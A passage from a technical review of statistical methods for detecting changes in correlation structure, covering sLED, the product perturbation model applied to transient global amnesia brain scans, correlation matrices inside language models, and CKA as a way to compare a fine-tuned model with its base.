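| Spiked | Noisy diagonal | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Spiked | Groups of ten | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Spiked | Fading with distance | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Spiked | Imitating gene data | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

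sLED detected nearly all the block changes, but in three of the four spiked cases its power was close to the 5 per cent false-alarm rate. With only 100 variables, its power in those three cases had been 0.51, 0.97 and 0.97.

The difference comes from how the simulations scale. As the total number of variables rose from 100 to 500, the block grew from 10 variables to 50 and the individual changes did not shrink, so the leading eigenvalue grew as well. For the spiked change, the eigenvalue rose by only 16 per cent relative to the starting variances, while the change was spread over five times as many variables. The noise also increased with the number of variables. The block results therefore show how well sLED does when the total change grows with the number of variables, and would not apply to a fixed amount of change spread over more variables.

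The analyst also has to choose R. In these simulations R was 9 per cent of the variables, close to the true block size of 10 per cent, which might have favoured sLED. However, sLED's power to detect block changes stayed high when Zhu and colleagues varied R from 1 to 9 per cent.

More recent work combines statistics so that the analyst does not have to guess the form of the change. Lam, Dörnemann and Dette (2025), in *A New Two-Sample Test for Covariance Matrices in High Dimensions*, add a comparison of the two matrices' leading eigenvalues to the sum-of-squares test. They prove that the two statistics are independent in large samples under the null, which lets them merge the two p-values into one test. They compare the leading eigenvalue of each matrix, whereas sLED uses the leading eigenvalue of the difference between the matrices. If fine-tuning rotated the dominant direction without changing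 its variance, their eigenvalue comparison would miss the change, and only the sum-of-squares part could detect it.

### The schizophrenia data

The CommonMind Consortium measured gene activity in postmortem brain tissue from 258 people with schizophrenia and 279 controls. It sorted 16,423 genes into 35 modules of genes that tend to be active together. Zhu and colleagues tested M2c, a module of 1,411 genes, because it was the only one with an excess both of genes whose average activity differed between patients and controls and of genes that earlier studies had linked to the disease. They scaled every gene to a standard deviation of 1, so the test compared correlation matrices.

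They expected between 1 and 10 per cent of the genes to be involved and set R to 1 per cent, or about 14 genes. With 1,000 permutations, the p-value was 0.014. The average p-value stayed below 0.02 when they raised R in steps to 9 per cent, and results were similar when they changed the module's boundaries to include between 1,248 and 1,708 genes. The 1,000 permutations took 40 minutes on a single processor core.

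Of the 1,411 genes, 113 had non-zero leverage, and 25 of these accounted for 99.9% of the total leverage. Zhu and colleagues call these 25 the primary genes and the other 88 the secondary genes. The main difference was that correlations between the two sets were lower in patients. Only six of the 113 genes also differed significantly in average activity, so comparing averages would have missed most of them.

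The choice of R may explain part of this concentration. With R at about 14, the absolute weights could sum to at most 3.76, whereas 25 equal weights would sum to 5, so the algorithm had to give some genes larger weights than others whatever the true pattern was. The ranking does not seem to depend on this limit, because the same 25 genes stayed at the top when R rose to about 127.

The secondary genes included an excess of genes involved in synapses (the connections between nerve cells), particularly in calcium transport and glutamate receptors, both of which genetic studies had already linked to schizophrenia. This is encouraging, but the whole module was already associated with synaptic function, so a random selection of its genes might show some of the same excess. *Limited Association between Schizophrenia Genetic Risk Factors and Transcriptomic Features* (2021) supports the choice of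 module. Of four modules with an excess of inherited schizophrenia risk, only M2c also had an excess of genes whose activity differed in patients. That analysis did not test whether correlations changed. Zhu and colleagues write that the biological basis of the pattern is unclear and that the pattern needs checking in independent data.

### Choosing which matrix to compare

The permutation procedure works for any matrix that describes relationships between variables, so sLED is not limited to covariances or correlations. Zhu and colleagues also compared weighted adjacency matrices, whose entries are the absolute correlations raised to a power β. A high power emphasises strong relationships. With β = 9, a fall in correlation from 0.9 to 0.8 changes the entry by 0.25, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 changes it by only 0.002.

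For β = 1, 3, 6.5 and 9, the p-values were 0.020, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.006, and the last three remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four tests. As β increased, the top genes were increasingly "hub" genes with strong correlations to many others. One drawback of taking absolute values is that the matrix doesn't change when a correlation flips from 0.5 to −0.5.

The choice of matrix mattered even more in an autism study. In *Constructing local cell-specific networks from single-cell data*, Wang, Choi and Roeder (2021) applied sLED to gene activity in individual brain cells, where many measurements are zero. For each cell and each pair of genes, they tested whether cells with similar activity in both genes were more common than expected if the genes were independent. They then averaged the yes-or-no results over cells to get a matrix of how often each pair appeared connected.

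Wang and colleagues compared cells from people with and without autism in 13 cell types, using 942 genes linked to the condition. After correction for multiple testing, sLED found differences in 10 cell types with their new matrices and in none with ordinary correlation matrices. They also simulated genes with a purely linear relationship, and their matrices still recovered the networks better than ordinary correlations did, which they attribute to the many zeros in the data. Some of the additional differences found in the autism data could still be false positives.

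### Searching for sets of variables

sLED first tests whether anything changed and then ranks the variables. Bodwin, Zhang and Nobel (2016), in *A testing-based approach to the discovery of differentially correlated variable sets*, instead search directly for sets of variables that are more strongly correlated with one another in one condition than in the other. They call their method differential correlation mining. For a variable i and a set A, they define

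```
Δ(i, A) = average over j in A of (correlation of i and j in condition 1
                                  − correlation of i and j in condition 2)
```

A set qualifies if Δ is positive for every variable in it and no variable outside it, and if it cannot be split into smaller sets with the same property. The definition allows any amount of correlation common to both conditions. To find sets whose correlations fell, the analyst swaps the two conditions.

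The algorithm starts with a set of about 50 variables and improves it by swapping members in and out. It then tests every variable in the data against the current set and makes a new set from those with a significantly positive Δ, using the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. It repeats this step until the set stops changing, then removes the set's shared pattern from the data and searches for another set.

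Unlike leverage, this procedure gives an error rate for the individual variables. The guarantee is limited because the p-values are calculated as if the set had been fixed in advance, but the algorithm chose it from the same data. The evidence that the final sets contain few false members comes mainly from simulations. With 1,000 variables, 100 of them in the true set, and 100 observations per group, the method began to find the set reliably when the correlations within it differed by about 0.2 between the groups. It also rarely reported a set when strong correlations were the same in both groups, whereas most of the competing methods produced false sets in that case.

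Differential correlation mining can miss a variable whose correlations rose with half of a set and fell with the other half, because averaging those changes could give a Δ of zero. sLED can handle such a change because the weights in its direction can be negative. But differential correlation mining never has to store a full p-by-p matrix, which makes it practical for 100,000 variables or more.

Bodwin and colleagues compared two types of breast cancer and found 18 sets of 13 to 165 genes that were more correlated with each other in one type than in the other. One set of 46 genes was strongly associated with the immune response. They also compared one person's brain activity during language and movement tasks, across 91,282 locations. The first set they found contained 913 locations on the brain's surface, including a cluster near an area known for language processing, although the method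 did not use the locations' positions. The samples in that analysis were successive moments in one scan, which are not independent, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

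## Amnesia brain scans: testing which variables changed

sLED gives no error rate for individual variables, and it can give weight to variables that did not change. Faran and colleagues address both problems by assuming that a change to a variable multiplies all its correlations by the same factor, the perturbation parameter α, and testing whether each variable's α differs from 1.

Researchers developed the method for brain scans of people at rest. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records blood oxygen levels, an indirect measure of neural activity, about once a second. Averaging the signal within each brain region and correlating the regions over time gives one correlation matrix per person. An illness that disturbs one region may slightly weaken its correlations with dozens of others, and each change may be too small to detect on its own.

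### One factor per variable

Call the healthy controls group A and the patients group B. The model for the average correlation of variables j and k is

```
ρ_B(j,k) = ρ_A(j,k) × α_j × α_k      for j ≠ k
```

The parameter α_j is less than 1 if variable j's correlations weakened and more than 1 if they strengthened. Suppose there are three variables and only the first changed, with α_1 = 0.8:

```
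pair       group A   group B   ratio
1 and 2      0.5      0.40      0.8  =  α_1 × α_2
1 and 3      0.4      0.32      0.8  =  α_1 × α_3
2 and 3      0.3      0.30      1.0  =  α_2 × α_3
```

An analyst who saw only the two sets of correlations could recover the factors from their ratios. Multiplying the first two ratios and dividing by the third gives α_1² = 0.64, so α_1 is 0.8 and the other two factors must be 1.

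One assumption of the model is that a changed variable's stronger correlations change by more. In the example, the correlation of 0.5 fell by 0.10 and the one of 0.4 by 0.08. Another assumption is that all of a variable's correlations weaken together or strengthen together. If a variable's correlations rose with half its partners and fell with the other half, its α could stay close to 1 and the test would not detect the change.

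Faran and colleagues also considered adding α_j + α_k to each correlation instead of multiplying. They argue that adding may suit variables that start out nearly uncorrelated, but that with many sizeable correlations it becomes unstable and can produce a correlation matrix that no real data could have.

### When the model is exact

The product form holds exactly if the only thing that changes is a variable's independent variance, meaning the part of its variation that is unrelated to every other variable. Let the new value of variable j be y_j = x_j + e_j, where e_j is noise unrelated to anything else. Then

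```
cov(y_j, y_k)   =  cov(x_j, x_k)
var(y_j)        =  var(x_j) + var(e_j)
corr(y_j, y_k)  =  corr(x_j, x_k) × α_j × α_k

where α_j  =  sd(x_j) / sd(y_j)
```

The noise increases the standard deviations without changing the covariances, so every correlation of variable j shrinks by the same factor. An α of 0.8 corresponds to a 56 per cent increase in variance, because 1/0.8² is about 1.56.

Removing independent variance gives an α above 1, but α is limited because a variable cannot lose more independent variance than it has. If three variables all correlate at 0.9, an α_1 of 1.2 would require correlations of 1.08, which is impossible. Faran and colleagues prove that the model always gives a valid correlation matrix if every α is between 0 and 1. For larger values, they give a sufficient condition for validity that depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the original matrix.

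*Disambiguating brain functional connectivity* (Duff, Makin and colleagues, 2018) derives the same formula for two brain regions that each gain some unrelated signal. In that case α is a ratio of standard deviations, so the expected fall in correlation can be calculated from the measured variances. If a region's correlations dropped by 20 per cent but its variance stayed the same, added noise could not explain the drop.

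Another kind of change also has the product form. Suppose half of a variable's variance comes from signals it shares with the others. If the shared part shrinks to 0.69 of its former amplitude and the independent part stays the same, all the variable's correlations are multiplied by 0.8, as they could be with added noise. But its variance falls by 26 per cent, whereas the added noise would raise it by 56 per cent. The estimated α is the same in both cases, so an analyst needs the variances to tell them apart.

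Duff and colleagues test this by simulating the range of correlations that the measured variances would allow under a given explanation, including sampling error, and checking whether the observed correlation lies within it. In their fMRI data, changes in the strength of existing signals could explain a substantial proportion of the changes in correlation. An auditor could compare variances between two checkpoints in the same way. However, fine-tuning may also rescale a neuron, which complicates the comparison because it changes the neuron's variance but not its α.

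### When the data determine the factors

Each factor appears only in products with other factors, so the data do not always determine it. With two variables, the single ratio gives α_1 × α_2, and any pair of numbers with that product fits equally well. If all the original correlations are zero, the factors have no effect, because they only multiply zeros. This method therefore could not estimate the factors for the invented layer of uncorrelated units used to compare the earlier tests.

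Faran and colleagues take logarithms, which turns each non-zero correlation into an equation for log α_j + log α_k. If no factor is zero or negative, the factors are identifiable when these equations have a single solution. There must be at least as many non-zero correlations as variables, but that may not be enough. Suppose four variables form a ring, in which each correlates only with its two neighbours:

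```
1 — 2
|   |
4 — 3
```

The four equations don't determine the four unknowns, because doubling α_1 and α_3 while halving α_2 and α_4 leaves all four products unchanged. Adding a non-zero correlation between variables 1 and 3 would create a triangle and determine all the factors. In general, every variable needs a chain of non-zero correlations connecting it to a loop with an odd number of variables, such as a triangle.

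Correlations computed from data are rarely exactly zero, but when a variable's correlations are weak, its factor is hard to estimate precisely. A 20 per cent fall in a correlation of 0.05, for example, is a change of only 0.01. The method is therefore least sensitive for variables that were nearly independent of the others to begin with.

### Estimating the factors

The original correlations are unknown too, so the method has to estimate them along with the factors. It alternates between the two:

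1. Start with every α at 1, and average everyone's matrices to get a first estimate of the original correlations.
2. Hold these correlations fixed and find the αs that bring the products ρ_A(j,k) × α_j × α_k closest to the patients' matrices.
3. Divide each patient's correlations by the estimated α_j × α_k, which undoes the estimated change, and average the results with the controls' matrices.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

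"Closest" in step 2 means the smallest weighted sum of squared differences. The weights are needed because the sampling errors of different correlations are related. For example, if every pair of variables correlates at 0.5, the errors of two sample correlations correlate at 0.39 when the two share a variable and at 0.22 when they don't. The method estimates these relationships as a matrix and weights the differences by its inverse. The matrix has a row for every pair of variables, so it becomes very large for a wide layer.

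Full weighting relies heavily on combinations of correlations that vary little by chance. This is efficient if the product model is correct, but if the model is wrong, small misfits in those combinations can dominate the estimates. Faran and colleagues therefore blend the matrix of error covariances with a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting it, which moves the result towards ordinary least squares. The estimates changed little when the identity matrix's share varied between 5 and 50 per cent.

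The procedure does not force any α to equal 1. Faran and colleagues expect most variables to be unchanged, but they don't build this into the estimates the way sLED limits the weights in its direction. The method therefore does not require guessing how many variables changed. As a future improvement, they suggest adding a ridge penalty, which would pull uncertain estimates together.

### Standard errors and tests

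The two earlier tests compute one matrix per group. Faran and colleagues have one matrix per person, so they can measure how much people in the same group differ. They use a sandwich estimator, named after the form of its formula:

```
V = S⁻¹ × U × (S⁻¹)'
```

At the final estimates, the weighted errors from all the people sum to zero. U measures how much the contributions to this sum vary from person to person, and S measures how quickly the sum changes as the αs change. For an ordinary average of n numbers, U is the sum of squared deviations from the average and S is n. V is then the usual squared standard error, apart from a small correction.

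A person's contribution includes scan noise, the person's differences from the rest of the group, and any misfit of the product model. The formula also allows for uncertainty in the original correlations. Successive moments in a scan resemble one another, but this does not make the standard errors too small, because each person counts as one replicate.

Each variable then gets a Wald test, which compares the estimate with its standard error:

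```
z_j = (estimated α_j − 1) / (s_j + s_0)
```

Here s_j is the standard error from V, and s_0 is a small constant that Faran and colleagues added because the unadjusted standard errors were slightly too small and produced slightly too many false findings. They convert each z_j to a p-value with the normal distribution and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the p variables, so the false discovery rate applies to variables.

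The standard errors are less reliable when the groups are very unequal in size, particularly when there are many more patients than controls. The method also assumes that the two groups contain different people. Faran and colleagues list comparing people with themselves as a future extension. Comparing two checkpoints on the same texts would be a comparison of that kind.

### Where the power comes from

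The amnesia study has 86 brain regions, so testing variables instead of pairs reduces the number of tests from 3,655 to 86. This lowers the Bonferroni-corrected threshold modestly, from 4.35 standard errors to 3.44.

Pooling usually brings the larger gain, because each α draws on a row of 85 correlations and combining them averages out some of their errors. If the errors are nearly independent and the correlations are of similar size, the row determines α about nine times as precisely as a single pair would (√85 ≈ 9.2). If every pair of regions correlates at 0.5, many of the errors are shared and the row is only about twice as precise as a single pair.

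The table shows how far each correlation involving one changed region must move, in standard errors of a single correlation, for each approach to detect the change half the time. The pairwise approach detects the change if any of the 85 pairs crosses its threshold. The figures are approximate and do not account for differences between people.

| Errors of the 85 correlations | Pairwise tests | One test per variable |
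|---|---|---|
| Nearly independent | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Related, with every pair at 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The advantage depends on the product model being at least roughly right. If only one correlation in a row changed, pooling the row would mostly add noise.

NIMH (2015), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes a simpler way to pool a row, which is to average all of a location's correlations into one "connectedness" score per person and then compare the scores between groups. This method needs no iterative fitting and keeps much of the spatial detail. But if a location's positive and negative correlations cancel out, its average stays near zero when they all weaken. The product model can still detect this change because it compares each correlation with its own original value.

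### Simulations that fit the model

Faran and colleagues first simulated data that followed the product model. They generated random correlation matrices, reduced or increased the factors of some variables, and drew a sample matrix for each simulated person. Their method had substantially more power than pairwise t-tests or sLED. The t-tests used Fisher's transformation, which makes the spread of a sample correlation nearly the same whatever its true value.

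The method detected a smaller share of the changed variables when more variables changed. One reason is that a shift in α_j changes the patients' correlation between variables j and k in proportion to ρ_A(j,k) × α_k, so there is less evidence about variable j when α_k has also shrunk. Too low an estimate of one factor can also partly offset too high an estimate of another. Faran and colleagues report strong negative correlations between estimates, which increased the variance of the estimates for changed variables.

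This matters for fine-tuning, which may well change many units at once. Testing individual units would still require fewer tests than testing pairs, but the evidence that any particular unit had changed would weaken as the units it is paired with also changed.

### Simulations that break the model

They then simulated changes that the product model cannot describe, using 32 variables and 50 people per group. In one set of simulations, ten variables formed a network and all 45 correlations within it moved towards zero by a fixed amount, while the ten variables' correlations with the other 22 stayed the same. In the other set, only two, six or ten separate pairs changed. The table shows how often each method detected a change.

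| What changed | Size of change | Product model | Pairwise t-tests | sLED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Network of 10 variables | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Network of 10 variables | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Network of 10 variables | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 2 pairs | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 6 pairs | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 10 pairs | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
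| 10 pairs | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.15 |

The product model was by far the best at detecting the network change, even though the change did not have the assumed form. It also did better than the pairwise tests in most of the simulations with separate pairs, but the pairwise tests did better when ten pairs changed by 0.06 (0.44 to 0.35). Of the three methods, only the pairwise tests identify which pairs changed.

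sLED did much worse here than in Zhu and colleagues' simulations of block changes. One reason may be that these correlations had mixed signs, so moving them all towards zero raised some and lowered others. If every entry of a ten-variable block changed by 0.06 in the same direction, the leading eigenvalue would be 0.54, but with random signs it would be roughly 0.35.

The product model detected changes well but did not locate them well. When the network's correlations changed by 0.06, it flagged 57 per cent of the ten changed variables, and also flagged variables outside the network. Faran and colleagues give a "false discovery rate" of 21 per cent, which they define as the share of unchanged items that a method rejected. On that definition, the product model wrongly flagged between four and five of the 22 unchanged variables in an average simulation.

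The figure may instead be an ordinary false discovery rate, the share of false findings among the flagged variables. For the pairwise tests, the same column lists about 4 per cent even in simulations where they almost never detected anything. If this meant 4 per cent of the 451 unchanged pairs, the tests would have produced about 18 false findings per simulation, which is hard to reconcile with such low power. If 21 per cent is a false discovery rate, the method wrongly flagged only one or two variables per simulation, though the rate is still about four times the intended 5 per cent.

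The product form causes the false findings. Fitting the weaker correlations inside the network requires lowering the factors of its ten members. This also lowers their predicted correlations with the other 22 variables, even though the actual correlations did not change. Raising the factors of those 22 variables above 1 can partly correct the error. In a simplified, unweighted fit to the logarithms of the ratios, these factors move about a fifth as far as the members' factors, in the opposite direction.

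The earlier four-unit example of an entry-sparse change shows the same problem. The correlation between units 1 and 2 fell from 0.5 to 0.2, and nothing else changed. The simplified fit gives α = 0.74 for units 1 and 2 and α = 1.16 for units 3 and 4, so with enough data, a test would flag units 3 and 4 as well as units 1 and 2.

An analyst can look for this by comparing the fitted and observed differences pair by pair. If the misfit is concentrated in a block, the change is probably a network change. Faran and colleagues also suggest using several factors per variable and summing their products, which would make the model more flexible but increase the number of tests.

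### Testing regions without the product form

*SpARCD* (Yoffe, Ben-Zion and colleagues, 2026) also gives a result for each brain region, but does not assume that a region's correlations all change by the same factor. It measures the relationship between two regions with distance correlation, which can detect curved relationships as well as straight-line ones. With unlimited data, distance correlation is zero only if the regions are independent. The method builds a network of these values for each condition, filters out part of each network's structure, and finds the leading eigenvectors of the difference between the two filtered networks. Each region gets a score from these eigenvectors and a p-value from a permutation test.

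In simulations by Yoffe and colleagues, the method had more power than conventional tests of single connections when the relationships were non-linear. They also used it to compare brain scans from two tasks, matching emotional faces and matching shapes, in 113 people with post-traumatic stress disorder and 42 controls. In both groups, the regions that differed between tasks belonged to visual processing networks.

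SpARCD may be less sensitive to the kind of change that Faran and colleagues study. Before comparing the networks, it divides the strength of each connection by the square root of the product of the two regions' total connection strengths. If all of one region's connections to other regions fell to 0.64 of their former strength, its total would fall by a similar factor, so the divided values would fall only to about 0.8 of their former level. This division suits a search for altered patterns of connection, but it hides part of a uniform weakening.

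### The amnesia patients

Faran and colleagues applied their method to transient global amnesia, in which a person suddenly loses the ability to form new memories and usually recovers within a day. Small lesions often appear in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain important for memory. The condition is a useful test case because the disturbance is thought to begin in one place, but it is hard to study because patients are rare and must be scanned within hours.

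Faran and colleagues searched the whole brain, using data on 86 regions in each of 14 patients and 23 controls. Earlier researchers had found weaker correlations in such patients, but they had decided in advance to search only the hippocampus and related regions.

The product model found one significant region, the right amygdala, which is next to the hippocampus and has a role in emotion. Two other regions came close:

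| Region | Estimated α | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Right amygdala | 0.78 | 0.024 |
| Left amygdala | 0.84 | 0.071 |
| Left hippocampus | 0.89 | 0.082 |

An α of 0.78 means the right amygdala's correlations were about 22 per cent weaker in patients, if its partners did not change. Its p-value was about 0.0003 before the correction for 86 tests. Multiplying that by 3,655 instead of 86 would give about 1, so this result depended on the smaller number of tests as well as on pooling.

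Faran and colleagues checked the result in two ways. First, they resampled the patients and controls 300 times and re-estimated the factors each time. The spread of these estimates differed from the calculated standard errors by 8.4 per cent on average. Second, they ran a permutation test, which does not rely on the standard errors. They transformed the patients' matrices so that their average nearly matched the controls', then divided all 37 people at random into new groups. At least one region's α was as far from 1 as the right amygdala's had been in the real data in only 3 per cent of 300 shuffles.

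The number of significant regions has nevertheless changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version, with 12 patients and 17 controls, reported five: the left hippocampus, both amygdalae and two parts of the left temporal pole. Pairwise t-tests on the same data found no significant pairs (the smallest adjusted p-value was 0.37). The product model's estimates for the amygdalae and the hippocampus were almost the same as in the current version, so the drop from five regions to one comes mainly from larger estimated uncertainty. The blended weights may explain some of that increase, since more blending gives larger standard errors.

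The estimates tended to be too high, possibly because of how the scans had been processed, so the earlier version also shifted them all to make their median 1. This is reasonable only if most regions did not change. If an illness or fine-tuning weakened more than half of the variables by a similar amount, the correction would make those variables look unchanged and the rest look stronger.

A separate study, *Memory and Resting‐State Connectivity in Acute Transient Global Amnesia* (El Otmani, Barbeau and colleagues, 2026), gives partial support. The researchers scanned 20 patients, half of them within about seven hours of the first symptoms, and 20 controls. They examined a network of 15 regions involved in memory for events, testing all of each region's connections within the network together. Three regions differed significantly: the parahippocampal gyrus on each side, which lies beside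 the hippocampus, and the left posterior cingulate cortex, further back in the brain. The parahippocampal regions' correlations with the rest of the network were weaker in the acute phase and had returned to normal three months later.

Pooling each region's connections therefore detected local changes in a second group of patients. Pooling all the connections in the network showed no significant change, although the average correlation was lower in the patients (p = 0.17). The local changes were mainly in connections from the parahippocampal regions to a few others, so a method that weakens all of a region's correlations by one factor would describe them only roughly.

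The amygdala was one of the 15 regions but did not differ significantly. This does not rule out the earlier finding, because El Otmani and colleagues tested its connections within the memory network, not with the whole brain. Faran and colleagues suggest that a disturbed amygdala could explain why patients are often anxious during an episode, and El Otmani and colleagues also measured higher anxiety in the acute phase. But with 14 patients and one significant region, the evidence for the amygdala's involvement is weak.

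## Correlation matrices measured inside language models

Researchers have already computed correlation matrices inside language models, though not to test what fine-tuning changed. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) borrow their approach from brain imaging. Their method, graph probing, uses one correlation matrix per text, whereas Faran and colleagues had one per person.

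### Predicting perplexity from correlations

The researchers run the model on a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens and record every unit's activation in one layer. They then correlate each pair of units across the tokens. They call the units neurons, but the number per layer (768 for GPT-2, 896 for Qwen2.5-0.5B) is the width of the residual stream, so the units are residual stream coordinates, not MLP neurons.

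Zheng and colleagues did this for about 10,000 web texts per model and also measured each text's perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the text well. On 80 per cent of the texts, they trained a probe, a small separate model, to predict perplexity from the correlation matrix, and other probes to predict it from the activations. The table shows R², the share of the variation in perplexity that each probe explained on the remaining texts.

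| Model | Activations, linear probe | Activations, small neural network | Correlations, linear probe | Correlations, small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Some of this advantage may come from the amount of input, since 768 units have 294,528 correlations but only 768 activations per token. However, R² stayed above 0.6 when the probe received only the strongest 1 per cent of the correlations. Text length could also help the probe. If tokens were independent, two unrelated units would typically correlate at about 0.06 by chance in a text of 256 tokens and at 0.03 in one of 1,024. A probe could therefore estimate text length from the matrix, which would help because models tend to predict longer texts better, as those texts provide more context.

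The matrices also vary with subject matter. Zheng and colleagues averaged Qwen2.5-0.5B's matrices over exam questions in each of ten subjects and correlated the averages. All the correlations were above 0.9, but those among mathematics, physics and engineering were above 0.98, while those between these three subjects and law were below 0.95. Giving the base and fine-tuned models the same texts avoids mistaking a difference in subject for an effect of fine-tuning. Even then, fine-tuning that made the model slightly worse at predicting those texts might shift many correlations at once.

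### Hub units

Some units correlate strongly with many others, and Zheng and colleagues call these hubs. They averaged the matrices of two Qwen2.5 models over all texts, picked the 50 units with the strongest connections, and checked how often the same units ranked as hubs in individual texts. Nearly 40 of the 50 did so in every text.

This stability is some evidence that a trained residual stream has preferred coordinates, although its design doesn't make any coordinates special. Strong hubs may concentrate much of the variance in one direction, so for the maximum and sum-of-squares tests, a bootstrap or permutation threshold would be safer than the standard formulas. For the product model, hubs are the easiest units to study because their original correlations are strong.

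Zheng and colleagues then set 1 per cent of the units in a middle layer to zero at every token and tested the models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Zeroing random units lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent, and zeroing the units with the highest activations lowered it by at least 20 per cent. Zeroing the top hubs lowered it by 45 per cent in the smallest of five Qwen2.5 models and by 70 per cent in the largest. These figures are probably percentages of each model's original accuracy. A 70 per cent fall would then take a model that started near 80 per cent accuracy down to about 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options. If so, the larger models lost more because they started further above chance, not because they depended more on their hubs.

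Silencing a unit removes both its activation and its correlations, so the experiment shows that these units matter but not that their correlations do. He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) tried to test the correlations more directly in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*. In models that process images and text together, they again found that hubs recur across inputs and that silencing them does more damage than silencing the most active units. They then took a strongly connected pair of units and replaced one unit's activations with its partner's, random values, or its partner's values with the sign reversed. Copying the partner did little harm, random values did more, and reversed values did the most.

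He and colleagues conclude that the sign and alignment of the two units' activity matter. But the size of the disturbance could produce the same order. For two units with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, the average squared change to the replaced unit is

```
partner's values             2 × (1 − r)      0.2 for r = 0.9
unrelated random values      2                2.0
partner's values, reversed   2 × (1 + r)      3.8 for r = 0.9
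```

They also scaled a single hub in one model, InternVL3-1B, and its accuracy fell whether they strengthened or weakened the hub. Changing one hub may affect behaviour more than a similar change to many ordinary units, so an auditor needs to know which units changed.

### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers usually compare the internals of two models with a single similarity score. One of the most popular is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Both checkpoints, A and B, process the same inputs, and the analyst subtracts each unit's mean. The linear version of CKA is then

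```
CKA  =  C_AB / √(C_AA × C_BB)

C_AB  =  sum of the squared covariances of every unit in A with every unit in B
C_AA  =  the same sum for the units of A with one another
C_BB  =  the same sum for the units of B with one another
```

The CKA score lies between 0 and 1. An equivalent way to calculate it is to measure how similar each checkpoint's activations are for every pair of inputs, put these similarities in one table per checkpoint, and measure how well the two tables agree. CKA therefore compares how the checkpoints arrange the inputs, regardless of what individual units do. If fine-tuning only swapped the roles of two units, CKA would still be 1, although many entries of the correlation matrix would have changed.

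A CKA score alone also cannot show whether fine-tuning changed a few units a lot or all of them a little. In the invented layer of 768 uncorrelated units with a variance of 1, replacing ten units with unrelated noise of the same variance would give a CKA of 758/768, or 0.987. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.013 to every unit would give 1/1.013, which is also 0.987. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, report a very similar value, 0.988, for LLaMA2-7B and its chat version.

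Because CKA squares the covariances, the directions with the most variance dominate it. Suppose one direction in the layer had a variance of 100 and the other 767 each had a variance of 1. Replacing all 767 with unrelated noise would lower CKA only to 10,000/10,767, or 0.93.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) found this weakness in a real model in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They judged similarity measures by two standards from statistical testing: sensitivity to changes that matter, and specificity, which means not reacting to changes that don't matter. To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal components (the independent directions of variation) from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, one by one, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detected when the measured difference exceeded the typical difference between two BERT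 models trained from different random starting weights.

CKA did not detect the deletions until 97 per cent of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier predicting sentiment from the layer had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where chance is 50. A version of canonical correlation analysis detected the deletions at about 55 per cent, but it had poor specificity. By this measure, the seventh layers of two BERT models with different starting weights were less alike than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other and measures the remaining difference, was a compromise between the two and detected the deletions at about 85 per cent.

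Ding and colleagues also compared 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary test examples, but their accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading ones ranged from almost 0 to nearly 60 per cent. They checked whether copies whose activations differed more from the most accurate copy's also differed more in accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for the version of canonical correlation analysis. This is encouraging for auditing because activations from ordinary examples alone contained some information about behaviour on the misleading ones. When the copies differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning, the correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.24.

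A larger benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), ran six tests on 24 similarity measures. Some tests check whether a measure tracks differences in two models' accuracy or outputs, and others check whether it can separate groups of models deliberately trained in different ways, for example on randomised labels. No measure was consistently best. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for models of graphs.

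Even for language models, CKA did well on only some of the tests. For BERT on sentiment classification, its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with differences in the models' output probabilities, but almost none (−0.06) with differences in accuracy. Another test grouped models by how reliable the artificial clues to the right answer were in their training data. CKA scored 0.38 out of 1 at telling these groups apart, while the best measures scored 0.64. Auditors would particularly want to detect this kind of difference, because a model that relies on a misleading clue can look normal until the clue is wrong.

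### What counts as a high score

A CKA of 0.95 is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) measured 0.95 between the first layers of an image network before and after fine-tuning. Two copies of the network whose weights they had scrambled with random noise scored 0.99. The scrambled copies had learned nothing in common, but they scored high because similar images produced similar activations in both.

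Cui and colleagues correct for this by estimating the part of each network's similarity table that follows from the similarity of the inputs and subtracting it. The corrected scores were 0.72 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.43 for the scrambled pair. To decide which scores were unusually high, they had to create a null distribution from 50 pairs of random networks.

That distribution shows how similar two networks can look when neither has learned anything. An auditor comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version instead needs to know how far harmless fine-tuning would lower CKA, because an unchanged model has a CKA of exactly 1 on the same texts and almost any change to the weights lowers it. This can't be calculated from the CKA formula. One could estimate it by fine-tuning the base model many times on harmless data, but that would take a lot of compute, and the resulting p-value would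 still apply to the layer as a whole without identifying any units.

### Testing whether two models are related

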